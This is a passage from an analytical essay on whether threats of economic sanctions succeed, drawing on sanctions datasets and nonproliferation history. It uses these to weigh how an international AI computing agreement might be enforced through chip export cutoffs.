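The third objection is that governments care only about wealth in economic disputes, but in security disputes they also care about relative power. Drezner doubts that the two are so easy to separate, because the United States has used Section 301 most forcefully when it wanted to gain on economic rivals.

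He adds that his conclusion holds even if the critics are right about stakes and relative power. Higher stakes would make sanctions fail more often overall, but most of the remaining successes should still come before sanctions are imposed.

This last argument fails in one of the models he cites. In Morgan and Miers's game, the success rate of imposed sanctions does not depend on how many targets are weak, and in the earlier example with a sender cost of 2 it stays at 17 per cent. But if higher stakes cut the share of weak targets from 60 to 30 per cent, the share of threats that succeed immediately drops from 52 to 15 per cent. If we exclude threats that led to sanctions, as Drezner does, the success rate of threats drops from 71 to 30 per cent. Threats could therefore have a big advantage over imposed sanctions in disputes over fishing nets, but little or none in disputes over weapons.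 Although a limit on computing power would look like an environmental rule on paper, a government that believed its security depended on AI would not treat it as one.

Some direct evidence comes from security disputes. In earlier work, Drezner recorded 39 occasions when Russia used or threatened sanctions in the 1990s, with a success rate of 59 per cent. The institute behind *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* listed only five Russian cases for the same period, with a success rate of 40 per cent. Some of the concessions Russia won were large, including the transfer of nuclear weapons by its neighbours. The comparison suggests that a wider search finds more successes, but it is weak evidence because it mixes threats with imposed sanctions and the institute's list has only five cases.

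### The TIES counts

The TIES team aimed to collect threats on every subject and from every sender. They searched news databases, yearbooks and newspaper indexes for words such as "embargo" and "asset freeze", summarized each candidate case, and had coders fill in the variables from the summaries. For some cases, two or more people each did this work so that the team could check how closely they agreed.

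Of the 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005, the sender imposed sanctions in 845 and only threatened them in 567. Slightly under half the cases are pure trade disputes, and the United States is the main sender in 48 per cent. Morgan and colleagues define success in three ways, and apply each definition first to all the cases and then to only the 1,024 whose outcome they know.

| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all cases | Share of cases with a known outcome |
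|---|---|---|---|
| The target gives in, fully or partly | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| The target gives in or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |
| Coders judge that the sender achieved more of its goals than the target did | 454 | 32% | 44% |

So the same cases can support a success rate for economic pressure of about a quarter or more than half. The low figure counts disputes as failures if they were still running or if the coders could not determine the outcome. The high figure drops those disputes and counts settlements as successes even when the sender also made concessions. If a state broke an AI agreement, a settlement might return it to the agreed limit in exchange for something else, or it might set a looser limit. TIES would record both settlements in the same way.

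The dataset also counts each target as a separate case, even when one campaign threatens many targets, so the cases aren't all independent tests of whether threats work. Between 2000 and 2005 the United States pressed members of the new International Criminal Court to sign treaties exempting Americans from prosecution, and threatened them with sanctions if they refused. This one campaign accounts for 71 cases, or 5 per cent of the dataset.

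Morgan and colleagues thought a success rate of 56 per cent was so high that they checked whether most of the successes had come at the threat stage. Of the 576 successes on the broader definition, 262 came before sanctions were imposed and 314 came after. In Drezner's data, by contrast, 90 of 115 successes came before imposition.

This looks like a contradiction, but much of it comes from how often senders carried out their threats. The United States imposed sanctions in 31 per cent of Drezner's cases, whereas senders did so in 60 per cent of TIES cases, which leaves far more room for late successes. If one divides the TIES successes as Drezner divides his, threats still come out ahead: 262 of the 567 cases without sanctions succeeded, or 46 per cent, against 314 of the 845 with sanctions, or 37 per cent. (Both figures count unknown outcomes as failures.)

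But the same 262 early successes make up only 19 per cent of all 1,412 cases. That figure understates the success rate of threats, because some TIES cases began with sanctions and have no recorded threat. A cleaner comparison would include only cases that began with a threat.

### Which threats to count

Morgan and Kobayashi put together such a sample from TIES for their tests of the Morgan and Miers model. It contains 625 threats, after they removed cases with missing information. They count full and partial acquiescence as success and leave out negotiated settlements. The cases divide as follows:

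- In 134 the target gave in before any sanction.
- In 206 the target held out and the sender did nothing.
- In 93 the target held out, the sender imposed sanctions, and the target then gave in.
- In 192 the target held out, the sender imposed sanctions, and the target still did not give in.

Imposed sanctions succeeded in 93 of 285 cases, or 33 per cent. The success rate for threats depends on which threats are counted. Of all 625 threats, 134, or 21 per cent, succeeded without sanctions being imposed. Those 134 make up 39 per cent of the 340 threats that never led to sanctions. Threats therefore have a lower success rate than imposed sanctions by the first measure and a higher one by the second, although the cases are coded the same way in both.

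Drezner used the second kind of count. One can recount his data using the first kind by assuming that the United States made a threat before every sanction it imposed.

| | Drezner: trade | Drezner: labour | Drezner: environment | Drezner: all | Morgan and Kobayashi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of threats | 86 | 33 | 76 | 195 | 625 |
| Success before sanctions, as a share of all threats | 47% | 45% | 46% | 46% | 21% |
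| Success before sanctions, as a share of threats that never led to sanctions | 56% | 58% | 92% | 67% | 39% |
| Success after sanctions, as a share of imposed sanctions | 33% | 0% | 53% | 42% | 33% |

The gap of 25 percentage points in Drezner's headline result shrinks to about 4. In environmental disputes it reverses, with success rates of 46 per cent for threats and 53 per cent for imposed sanctions. The 92 per cent figure, the most impressive in his study, owes a lot to how the cases were counted. When a target refused in these disputes, the United States nearly always imposed sanctions, and the case was then counted as an imposed sanction instead of a failed threat, so almost all the remaining threat cases were successes.

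In the TIES sample, 21 per cent of all threats succeeded without sanctions being imposed. A government deciding whether to make a threat needs this rate because it does not yet know whether the target will refuse, so it cannot exclude the threats that ended in sanctions. Adding the cases that succeeded after sanctions were imposed gives the success rate for the whole policy, 227 of 625, or 36 per cent. Applying that rate to a new threat assumes that the government would follow through about as often as past senders, who imposed sanctions after 58 per cent of refusals.

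For a government that has imposed sanctions after its threat failed, the relevant success rate is 33 per cent. The 39 per cent figure is the share of disputes ending without sanctions in which the target gave in, rather than the sender letting the matter drop. It is useful for showing that sanctions that were never imposed were often unnecessary. It is misleading as a forecast, because a government cannot know whether a dispute belongs to this group until the dispute has ended.

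Some targets would have changed their policy without a threat, and TIES records that a target gave in but not how much the threat contributed, so none of these rates measures the effect of the threat. The 33 per cent rate covers only targets that had refused a threat and that the sender then chose to punish. Comparing it with the 21 per cent rate therefore doesn't show that a sender would do better to skip the threat and impose sanctions at once.

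### Newer evidence

TIES stops in 2005, before any of the recent controls on chips. *EUSANCT Dataset* (Weber and Schneider 2020) covers 326 cases of sanctions threatened or imposed by the United States, the European Union and the United Nations from 1989 to 2015. It merges and updates TIES, the Hufbauer collection and a German dataset, so it is not an independent check on the older counts. But it has two advantages for studying security disputes. Its list of issues has no categories for trade practices or environmental policy, both of which TIES had. It also records threats and sanctions separately for each sender, which shows, for example, whether the European Union imposed sanctions while the United States only threatened them.

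Sanctions by the EU, the UN and the United States became neither more common nor more successful overall during the period. Success varies widely between the three, according to the University of Konstanz's *EUSANCT* project page, and the EU and the UN appear to have done better than the United States. The Weber and Schneider codebook has a category for denying strategic materials, with supercomputers, uranium and rocket technology as examples. A dispute over AI chips would fit this category, but the dataset ends before the main AI chip disputes began.

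*Sanction threats* (Morgan 2025), an encyclopedia entry, repeats the usual view that imposed sanctions often fail and threats often work, and still cites the TIES data. Morgan's own sample with Kobayashi supports a weaker claim, that including the threat stage more than doubles the number of successes, from 93 to 227. In that sample, a given threat was less likely to succeed than a given sanction.

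### Threats that nobody recorded

All these counts include only threats that someone noticed. Drezner gives several reasons why many threats in security disputes stay hidden. An episode that ends before sanctions begin may be too short to produce many documents, and those that exist are likely to be secret. A government that has given in does not want its voters or its rivals to know. The sender may keep quiet to protect the concession, to hide that it backed down, or to avoid embarrassing an ally.

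TIES contains some sanctions with no recorded threat before them. Morgan and Kobayashi think the sender probably did make a threat in these cases, either privately or in public without the coders finding a record of it. They had to leave these cases out of their sample. Any private threats in these cases failed at the threat stage, since sanctions followed. Private threats that worked, or that the sender dropped, do not appear in the data at all.

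People usually assume that most unrecorded threats succeeded, which would make the true success rate higher than 21 per cent. If all of them succeeded, adding about 104 to the 625 recorded threats would raise the rate to 33 per cent, the same as for imposed sanctions. That is one unrecorded success for every six recorded threats, which is plausible given how much diplomacy happens in private. But if two unrecorded threats failed and were quietly dropped for each one that succeeded, it would take thousands of unrecorded successes to close the gap.

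This problem affects Drezner's data less, because American law required officials to announce most of the threats. Even so, he thinks some governments probably changed their policies before Washington made any threat.

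## What makes a threat of sanctions succeed

About one recorded threat in five succeeds before any sanction takes effect, but some threats are much more likely to succeed than others. Researchers have studied why using regression, which estimates how the chance of success changes with one factor while others stay the same. Their clearest finding is that targets yield more often when the sanction would hurt them more. The evidence on credibility is weaker, and some of it depends on which failed threats a study leaves out. Nearly all the studies use the TIES data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had collected its own cases.

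### The cost to the target

A threat might work because it shows the target that the sender is determined, or because the target cannot afford the loss. Whang, McLean and Kuberski (2013) examined both explanations in *Coercion, Information, and the Success of Sanction Threats*. Walentek and colleagues report that the results supported the second, but object that the study measured the potential loss by total trade between the two countries, which few sanctions stop entirely.

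Walentek and colleagues used ratings by the TIES coders, who judged from news reports whether each sanction's cost to the target would be minor, major or severe. Among 280 threats that never led to sanctions, each step up this scale multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 5.9. A threat with a 30 per cent chance of success would therefore have about a 72 per cent chance if the sanction were one step costlier. The true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 12.

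They then added the cases in which the sender imposed sanctions, for a total of 556. Their estimates imply that each step in cost multiplies the odds of success by 4.9 for threats and by 3.1 for imposed sanctions, but this difference could easily be due to chance. A costlier sanction therefore seems to help the sender at both stages, with no sign that it helps threats more.

The figure of 5.9 is probably too high, because the 280 cases in Walentek and colleagues' sample exclude every threat that failed and led to sanctions. Morgan and Kobayashi found that senders carry out a threat more often when the sanctions would do the target major or severe harm. In their simplest regression, senders imposed such sanctions after about 66 per cent of refusals, compared with 55 per cent for less harmful sanctions. Failed threats of costly sanctions are therefore more likely to be missing from the sample,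 which makes such threats look more successful than they are. Hindsight may also have inflated the figure, since a coder who knows from the case summary that the target gave in may rate the threatened sanction as more costly.

*Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) avoids the sampling problem by counting a threat as a failure if sanctions followed. It covers 664 threats from 1971 to 2000. Earlier studies had linked 18 factors to success but disagreed about most of them, partly because each study included different factors in its regression. Bapat and colleagues therefore ran a regression for each of the 262,143 possible combinations of the 18. The economic cost to the target remained associated with success whichever other factors they included. Threats of major or severe harm succeeded more often than threats of minor harm, and the same was true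 of imposed sanctions.

The target's overall trade with the sender is a less reliable guide to whether a threat will succeed. In Walentek and colleagues' sample, a target that did 10 percentage points more of its trade with the sender had about 24 per cent higher odds of yielding. But neither Bapat and colleagues nor Morgan and Kobayashi found a clear relationship at the threat stage. Success seems to depend on the harm that the particular sanction would do, which favours a sender whose leverage comes from one product, such as AI chips.

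There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to chips. The coders estimated the harm to the target's economy as a whole, so they might have rated a chip cutoff as minor even if it crippled the country's AI industry. Bapat and colleagues also found that threats to restrict exports to the target, as a chip cutoff would, tended to succeed less often than threats of other sanctions. The direction was consistent across regressions, but in about half of them the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

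### The cost to the sender

A target may doubt that a sender will carry out a threat that would hurt the sender too. Morgan and Kobayashi's simplest regression, on 625 threats, supports this. In disputes that did not concern the sender's security, threats succeeded about 23 per cent of the time if the sanction would do the sender little harm, and 8 per cent if the harm would be major or severe. When they added other factors, which reduced the sample to 434 threats, the estimated effect was almost as large but no longer statistically significant. Bapat and colleagues found no systematic relationship between harm to the sender and success.

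The disagreement may simply reflect how few cases were expected to do more than minor harm to the sender. The averages that Walentek and colleagues report for TIES imply that coders expected that much harm in only about one case in twenty. If the share is similar among Morgan and Kobayashi's 625 threats, their estimate depends on roughly 30 of them. The data therefore contain little evidence about threats that would harm the sender that much if carried out, and a threat to withhold AI chips could well be one.

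Foreign aid is the opposite case, because a government saves money when it stops giving aid. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* argues that an existing aid relationship gives the sender more leverage when it threatens sanctions.

### Whether the target believes the threat

Researchers can't directly observe how credible a target finds a threat, so they look for things that should affect it. Walentek and colleagues reasoned that governments with close diplomatic ties know more about each other's intentions. They counted the alliances needed to link the sender to the target, so a direct ally is one step away and an ally's ally is two. They also scored the sender's democracy from 0 to 10 as a rough measure of its audience costs.

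Neither factor predicted whether a threat would succeed. Both estimates were in the expected direction, but they were small and could be due to chance.

How closely the two states were allied and how democratic the sender was both predicted how threats compared with imposed sanctions. Between direct allies, an imposed sanction had about half the odds of success of a threat that never led to sanctions. Between states three steps apart in the alliance network, it had about one and a half times the odds. Imposed sanctions had a little over half the odds of threats when the sender was fully democratic, but 2.6 times the odds when it had no democratic institutions. Walentek and colleagues take this as support for the bargaining models, in which good information and high audience costs favour threats.

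The alliance result is weaker evidence than it seems that allies understand each other's threats better. If they did, they should also have yielded to them more often, but threats succeeded about equally often however closely allied the states were. Most of the change came from imposed sanctions, which did worse between close allies than between distant states. Walentek and colleagues also mention the possibility that close allies can make their intentions clear in private, but that too should make threats between allies more successful.

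The result for democracies may come from how the study counts threats. When Morgan and Kobayashi counted every threat, democratic senders were no more successful with threats than other senders. But once a target had refused, democracies were clearly more likely to impose sanctions, by enough to raise a 50 per cent chance of imposition to 69 per cent. A democracy's failed threats are therefore more likely to be counted as imposed sanctions, which makes its remaining threats look more successful. The sanctions that democracies imposed also failed more often than those of other senders.

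Democratic leaders seem reluctant to back down from a threat, as the theory of audience costs predicts, but there is little evidence that this makes targets yield sooner. Perhaps targets do not notice this reluctance, or perhaps democracy is too crude a measure of what a leader would lose by retreating from a particular threat.

Whang and Kim (2015), in *International Signaling and Economic Sanctions*, asked whether even an imposed sanction convinces the target that the sender is determined. They fitted a signalling game to data to estimate how much a target changes its opinion of the sender after each move. Targets rarely changed their opinion when the sender imposed sanctions, but did so much more often when it made a military challenge. Whang and Kim argue that this is because most sanctions harm the sender so little that a bluffing government can impose them as easily as a determined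 one.

By that reasoning, an expensive sanction would be a better signal, because a government that gave up billions in chip sales would show that it took the dispute seriously. But the target would see this only after the cutoff began. Until then, the expense would be a reason to doubt the threat.

### The sender's record

A target can also look at what the sender did last time. Peterson, in *Sending a Message* (2013), tested this on American threats from 1971 to 2000. He found strong evidence that a target was less likely to yield if the United States had recently backed down against another state that resisted, and weaker evidence that it was more likely to yield if the United States had recently imposed sanctions on such a state.

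Walentek and colleagues found a similar pattern when they averaged how committed the sender had appeared in its earlier disputes, on a scale from 1 to 3. Among threats that never led to sanctions, each additional point roughly doubled the odds of success. Kleinberg's *Reputations in Economic Coercion* (2008) also concludes that a sender's record of carrying out threats affects whether later ones work.

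Kleinberg's main example is the American dispute with China in the 1990s. In 1980 the United States had granted China favourable trading status, which had to be renewed every year. After the Chinese government's massacre of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, American politicians repeatedly threatened to withdraw the status unless human rights improved. A business group estimated that withdrawal could eliminate 100,000 American jobs. China did not yield, and the United States never carried out the threat. In May 1994 President Clinton committed to renewing the status without conditions.

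Kleinberg argues that such retreats weaken a government's later threats. But a later target could draw a narrower lesson from this one. Washington may have backed down because it tends to bluff, or because this sanction was unusually expensive and American business opposed it. If the expense was the reason, later targets have good reason to doubt threats of other expensive sanctions but little reason to doubt threats of cheap ones.

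Imposing sanctions on one country to warn others may achieve less. Governments often say that sanctions send such a warning. To test this, Venteicher (2009), in *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, looked for changes in American relations with states in the same region as a sanctioned country, and with states that also abused human rights, after the United States imposed sanctions. He found no direct evidence that these states had responded, though he thought his data might have been too crude to detect a response.

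This is consistent with Peterson, who studied countries under threat, which had more reason to check Washington's record. Peterson's evidence was also weaker for imposed sanctions than for retreats. Backing down may therefore weaken a sender's next threat more than following through strengthens it. However, a regression cannot easily prove that targets are responding to the record itself. A strong export lobby that forces a government to retreat this year will probably still be there next year, and the next target may be responding to the lobby instead.

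### Demands, inducements and coalitions

A target can comply only if it knows what the sender wants. In one regression by Morgan and Kobayashi, covering 434 threats, those that clearly stated what the target had to change to avoid sanctions were far more likely to succeed. The estimated difference would raise a 10 per cent chance of success to about 32 per cent, and it was about as large in their more elaborate models.

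Some of this difference may have causes other than clarity. Senders may find it easier to be precise about small demands, such as the repeal of one regulation. Researchers coding the cases can also recognise compliance more easily when the demand was clear. Even so, the finding is encouraging for an agreement that sets a numerical limit on computing power, since a violator would know how to comply.

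Bapat and colleagues found that threats covering several issues tended to succeed less often than threats covering one, though this depended on which other factors they included in the analysis. Imposed sanctions tended to succeed more often when they covered several issues. Bapat and colleagues suggest that selection may explain such reversals, since the targets still resisting when sanctions begin are not typical of all those threatened.

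Bapat and colleagues also report that threats tended to work better when the sender offered something in return, such as aid or a trade concession. The evidence for this is much weaker than it appears, because the first version of TIES, which they used, recorded such offers in only 19 of its 888 cases. Morgan and colleagues later explained that the coders had not looked for offers in cases without sanctions, and warned against using the data to study inducements more generally.

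None of these regressions measures whether the target believed that complying would end the threat. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that researchers have focused too much on the credibility of threats and too little on the credibility of assurances. They cite a study of 15 prominent cases of American coercive diplomacy, mostly involving military pressure, which found no complete successes. The United States was plainly powerful enough to carry out its threats, so they think something other than a lack of power must explain the results. If assurances matter as much as they think, the regressions omit one of the main reasons threats succeed or fail.

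*Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (Bapat and Morgan, 2009) used the TIES data and found that sanctions succeeded more often when several countries imposed them together. Studies of the older Hufbauer collection had suggested the opposite. The advantage depended on how many issues were in dispute and whether an international institution was involved. Members of a coalition with several demands may disagree about which matter most, and the target can exploit this by meeting only some of them. An institution can coordinate the members and discourage them from leaving the cost to others.

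Coalitions may help a threat succeed mainly because they can do more harm. In Walentek and colleagues' regression that includes the sanction's expected cost, having several senders makes little difference to whether a threat succeeds. When they replace that cost with the target's trade with the sender, having several senders multiplies the odds of success by 3.7. The number of senders probably stands in for the missing cost, because the expected cost reflects what the whole coalition would do and trade with a single sender does not. The two regressions cover somewhat different cases, so this is only suggestive. If the same holds for chips, adding a country to the coalition would help if the target could otherwise buy from it, but would help little if that country makes nothing the target needs.

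International institutions, by contrast, seem to help sanctions succeed by more than the harm they add. In Bapat and colleagues' regressions, an institution's involvement was associated with more success at both the threat and imposition stages, whichever other factors were included, while the number of senders had no systematic effect. An institution might make a threat look more legitimate or harder to abandon. Institutions may also take on disputes in which the target has already accepted the rule it is breaking, and such targets might be more willing to comply anyway. A country that broke an AI agreement it had joined would be such a target.

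### Six predictions of the bargaining model

The studies discussed so far mostly examine which threats succeed. Morgan and Kobayashi instead asked whether governments behave as predicted by Morgan and Miers's bargaining model, in which each side bases its choices on the other's costs and stakes. They derived six predictions from the model and tested them on the same 625 threats.

| Prediction | Result in the TIES data |
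|---|---|
| Threats succeed more often when the sanction would cost the sender little | Supported at first, but not reliably once other factors are included |
| Threats succeed more often when the issue matters more to the sender | The opposite |
| Senders impose sanctions more often when these would cost the target little | The opposite |
| Senders impose sanctions more often when the issue matters more to the target | No clear relationship |
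| Imposed sanctions succeed more often when they cost the sender a lot | No clear relationship, or the opposite |
| Imposed sanctions succeed more often when the issue matters less to the sender | No clear relationship, or weak support |

The results changed little when Morgan and Kobayashi excluded disputes over trade practices or counted negotiated settlements as successes. They conclude that the model is wrong about what drives the two sides, and suspect that it leaves out how firms adjust to sanctions.

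The second result matters most for security disputes. Morgan and Kobayashi assumed that an issue was important to the sender if it involved territory, the supply of weapons to others, or military action by the target. When the sanction would have cost the sender little, threats over these issues succeeded about 11 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for other issues. The model predicts the reverse, because a sender that cares more about the issue should be more willing to impose sanctions.

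But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an issue's importance to the sender, because all three kinds of issue are also on Morgan and Kobayashi's list of issues important to the target. A dispute over territory usually matters to both sides, and a target that cares intensely about it is more likely to be tough in the model's sense. Fewer threats would then succeed even if the model were right. The result is better evidence that threats do poorly in security disputes than that targets ignore how much the sender cares.

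Bapat and colleagues report in one passage that threats succeed more often when the issue is important, but say in their conclusion that economic pressure as a whole works better when the issue is less important. These two statements are hard to reconcile because the researchers found no clear pattern for imposed sanctions.

The third result is more damaging to the model because it contradicts the odd prediction that senders carry out more painful threats less often. Real senders seem to reason more simply and carry out the threats they expect to hurt. This undermines the model's precise account of bluffing, but not the general idea that a target compares the cost of a sanction with what it would lose by giving in. The strong results for target cost fit that idea well.

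### What selection models can correct

Governments choose which threats to make and which to carry out, and this can bias an ordinary regression. Suppose leaders threaten sanctions that would be expensive for their own country only when they are unusually determined. Their determination makes these threats more likely to succeed, but no dataset records it. A regression would then show that sender cost barely reduces a threat's chance of success, even if the same threat from a typical leader would fail.

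Morgan and Kobayashi tried to correct for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates two equations together. The first predicted whether a state would threaten another in a given year, using about 847,000 observations, each pairing a possible sender with a possible target in one year between 1945 and 2005. The second predicted whether the threat succeeded. If states that seemed unlikely to make threats did so anyway and were unusually successful, that would suggest a hidden factor affected both the decision to threaten and the outcome, and the model would adjust its estimates. After this correction, higher sender cost was still associated with less success, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

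The correction is most trustworthy when it uses a factor that affects whether a state makes a threat but not whether the threat works. Morgan and Kobayashi used the size of the sender's economy, the distance between the two capitals, and whether the two states were already in a military dispute. The last is doubtful because fear of an attack may lead a target to give in to an economic threat.

Their model of imposed sanctions has a more visible problem. It estimates the correlation between the unrecorded factors that lead governments to impose sanctions and those that make sanctions succeed. The estimates were −1.00 and −0.98, on a scale from −1 to 1. Taken literally, this means that the unrecorded factors that lead a government to impose sanctions almost always make them fail. More probably, the data contain too little information to separate the two sets of factors.

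Walentek and colleagues did not use a selection model, reasoning that TIES records both threats and imposed sanctions. Those records let them compare the two groups, but do not show what would have happened if a target that yielded to a threat had refused and faced sanctions. Bapat and colleagues also analysed the threat and sanction stages separately, and left the selection between them to later research.

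Even a good selection model cannot correct errors or gaps in the underlying records. If coders misjudged how costly a sanction would be, the error remains in both equations. If a government made an unrecorded private threat, the model counts that pair of countries as having had no threat, whether or not the target gave in.

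## Standing threats against states seeking nuclear weapons

Much of the evidence so far comes from disputes over trade, labour or environmental rules. The effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons is a closer precedent for an AI agreement. Since the 1970s, American law has carried a standing threat of sanctions against any country that takes certain steps towards a bomb. The technology is dangerous, and the governments most tempted to defy the threat often think their survival is at stake.

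TIES cannot show whether a standing threat deters anyone, because Morgan and colleagues left out the countries that obeyed laws of this kind. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) looked for a deterrent effect by examining which countries started weapons programmes and which did not.

### The laws of the 1970s

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Congress responded with three main measures over the next four years. The Symington Amendment of 1976 cut off most American economic and military aid to countries that bought or sold uranium enrichment equipment without accepting full international inspection. The Glenn Amendment of 1977 applied similar cutoffs to countries that traded in reprocessing equipment, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, and to countries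 without recognised nuclear status that set off a nuclear explosion. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 ended exports of American reactors and fuel to countries that kept any of their nuclear facilities closed to inspectors.

Enrichment and reprocessing are the two ways to make the explosive material for a bomb, so the laws could take effect years before a country had one. The laws also made it harder for a president to back down. Presidents had been able to spare an ally by doing nothing, but now they needed a formal waiver, which Congress would notice. Miller argues that these laws, and the sanctions Washington began to impose regularly, made the threat credible.

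### Who starts a weapons programme

If the threat is credible, governments will weigh the likely sanctions before starting a nuclear weapons programme. Most of those with a lot to lose will decide against it, and most of those that go ahead will be governments that sanctions can barely hurt. This is the same selection effect as in the bargaining models, but it happens before there is any dispute to record.

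Miller tested the argument on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. The data supported his prediction that countries heavily dependent on the United States would become less likely to start weapons programmes once the threat became credible in the late 1970s. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) discusses the longer version of the argument in Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), where dependence covers trade, economic and military aid, and American troops stationed in the country.

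Sanctions against programmes already under way succeeded in three of 22 cases in the book, or 14 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for imposed sanctions in Morgan and Kobayashi's sample. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, compares judging the policy by these cases to judging traffic laws by the number of tickets while ignoring the drivers who obeyed the speed limit.

In Miller's account, an imposed sanction can still stop a programme if the government had underestimated either the chance of sanctions or the harm they would do. Hovi and colleagues think both mistakes can make a target yield late. Fuhrmann gives South Korea and Taiwan as examples of underestimating the chance, and Iraq and Iran as examples of underestimating the harm. That is four countries, but the tally of successes is three, perhaps because he regards Iran's retreat as temporary.

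Iraq is a doubtful example of sanctions working. It dismantled its nuclear programme after losing the 1991 Gulf War, while it was under UN inspection as well as an embargo. Drezner wrote in 1999 that Iraq had met UN demands only when it also faced military threats.

### South Korea and Taiwan

*The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (Miller, 2024) points out that both countries relied on American protection and began secret weapons programmes when they came to doubt it. South Korea's doubts followed President Nixon's 1970 decision to withdraw one of the two American divisions stationed there. President Park Chung-hee's government then arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. In 1975 American officials warned the government that the purchase endangered both the financing for its next nuclear power station and the wider security relationship. South Korea cancelled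 the plant in January 1976, though some weapons work continued for a while.

South Korea gave way to a private warning from an ally it could not do without, before the Symington Amendment became law in June 1976. The case is good evidence that dependence gives a sender leverage, but it does little to show whether a law announced in advance adds to that leverage.

Taiwan began its programme in the late 1960s, after China's first nuclear test. Under American pressure, it promised in 1976 to give up reprocessing. American officials remained suspicious, and the next year Taiwan agreed to dismantle its reprocessing facilities and temporarily shut down its main research reactor. Weapons-related work resumed and ended only in 1988, when a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing for the CIA defected and Washington made Taiwan close the reactor permanently.

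So the threats against Taiwan worked, but they took more than ten years and depended on an informant. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the roundtable, suggests that Taiwan may have believed the early threats and carried on anyway, either because it thought it could hide the work or because it feared that the United States would abandon it even if it stopped. Solving the first problem would have required better detection, and solving the second would have required a more convincing promise of support, rather than a stronger threat in either case.

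Besides trade, each of the two countries stood to lose the support of the power that protected it from a hostile neighbour. Few economic sanctions are nearly as severe. A chip cutoff alone would not threaten a country's survival, unless its government saw AI as essential to its defence.

### Pakistan and North Korea

Pakistan also depended on American aid, but the United States did not keep up the pressure. It cut aid in 1977 over another French reprocessing plant, restored it after France withdrew from the deal in 1978, and cut it again in April 1979 after discovering that Pakistan was building a secret enrichment plant. Eight months later Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed President Reagan to waive the Symington Amendment, and the administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion over six years. The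 United States cut aid again in 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal, but by then Pakistan could build a bomb. It sanctioned both India and Pakistan when they tested nuclear weapons in 1998, then lifted most of the remaining penalties in 2001, when it again wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

Jayita Sarkar, a historian who also reviewed Miller's book in the roundtable, takes such waivers as evidence that American policy was selective in practice. She also mentions that President Carter approved fuel shipments to India after the 1978 act passed. Miller replies that enforcement was uneven but far stricter than before 1964, when the United States rarely threatened sanctions and considered helping France build its arsenal. Both can be right, but deterrence depends on what other governments learned from Pakistan, and a government that expected to be useful to Washington had reason to hope for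 a waiver too.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller uses Pakistan and Taiwan to argue that a credible threat can stop an existing programme if the country is dependent and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. The argument needs qualification for Pakistan. Pressure on the supplier helped to stop the French plant, but Pakistan turned to enrichment and got its bomb, so the pressure at most delayed the bomb.

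North Korea, by contrast, had almost no trade with the United States, and no alliance or aid to lose. Its one long pause came from a bargain, the 1994 Agreed Framework, under which it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil, two power reactors and an easing of sanctions. Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (CNAS, 2019) notes that the freeze lasted eight years. The United States repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, and North Korea secretly began to enrich uranium. After the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. The increasingly severe UN sanctions that followed have not reversed the programme.

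Miller's theory predicts that sanctions would fail against a country this isolated. But it can explain such a failure only if dependence is measured beforehand, because otherwise one could call any country insulated once it had defied a threat. Miller's statistical work does measure dependence beforehand, using trade, aid and troop figures.

### Inferring deterrence from programmes that never began

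According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile, nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. At the earlier rate, about 11 more would be expected to start in the following 20 years. If each start was independent of the others, the chance of seeing two or fewer would be around one in a thousand. It is harder to show that sanctions caused the slowdown.

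Countries that depended on the United States often also had an American security guarantee, which reduced their need for a bomb. Miller accepts that American protection played a key role in keeping Germany and Japan non-nuclear. His comparison over time partly addresses this problem, because if protection alone explained the restraint of dependent countries, South Korea and Taiwan should have been just as restrained before the late 1970s, and they were not. But both began their programmes when American protection looked doubtful, and it later looked firmer. In 1979, for example, Carter shelved his plan to withdraw American ground troops from South Korea. The guarantees may therefore have become more reassuring at about the time the threats became more credible, and a before-and-after comparison cannot easily separate their effects.

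The NPT raises a similar problem because it came into force in 1970. The statistical models in Miller's book account for whether each country had ratified it, and both ratification and dependence lower the odds of a weapons programme. Fuhrmann objects that the treaty may have changed the rules even for countries outside it. Testing this would require comparing the years before and after 1970 as well as those before and after 1976, but the two comparisons overlap too much to give a clear answer. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, so the treaty was not enough on its own. This is a fair point, though many countries had not yet ratified the treaty, and it may have grown stronger as they did.

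Suppliers of nuclear technology also began to coordinate their export rules in the mid-1970s, through what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. These rules denied countries technology rather than coercing them, and might have stopped some programmes by making them harder to carry out. Miller doubts that they explain why no country firmly aligned with the United States has begun a programme since the late 1970s, while several others have. Export rules should have held back unfriendly countries at least as much as friendly ones. I find no equally simple reply to Miller's argument in the reviews.

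American allies were, however, also the countries with the firmest guarantees, so the pattern fits that explanation too.

Macdonald adds that Miller infers what governments thought from what they did. He agrees that more evidence from inside the target governments would have improved the book. The best evidence would be records of a cabinet that wanted a bomb but gave up the idea because it feared American sanctions. Without such records, it is hard to distinguish a country that the threat deterred from one that was never interested in a bomb.

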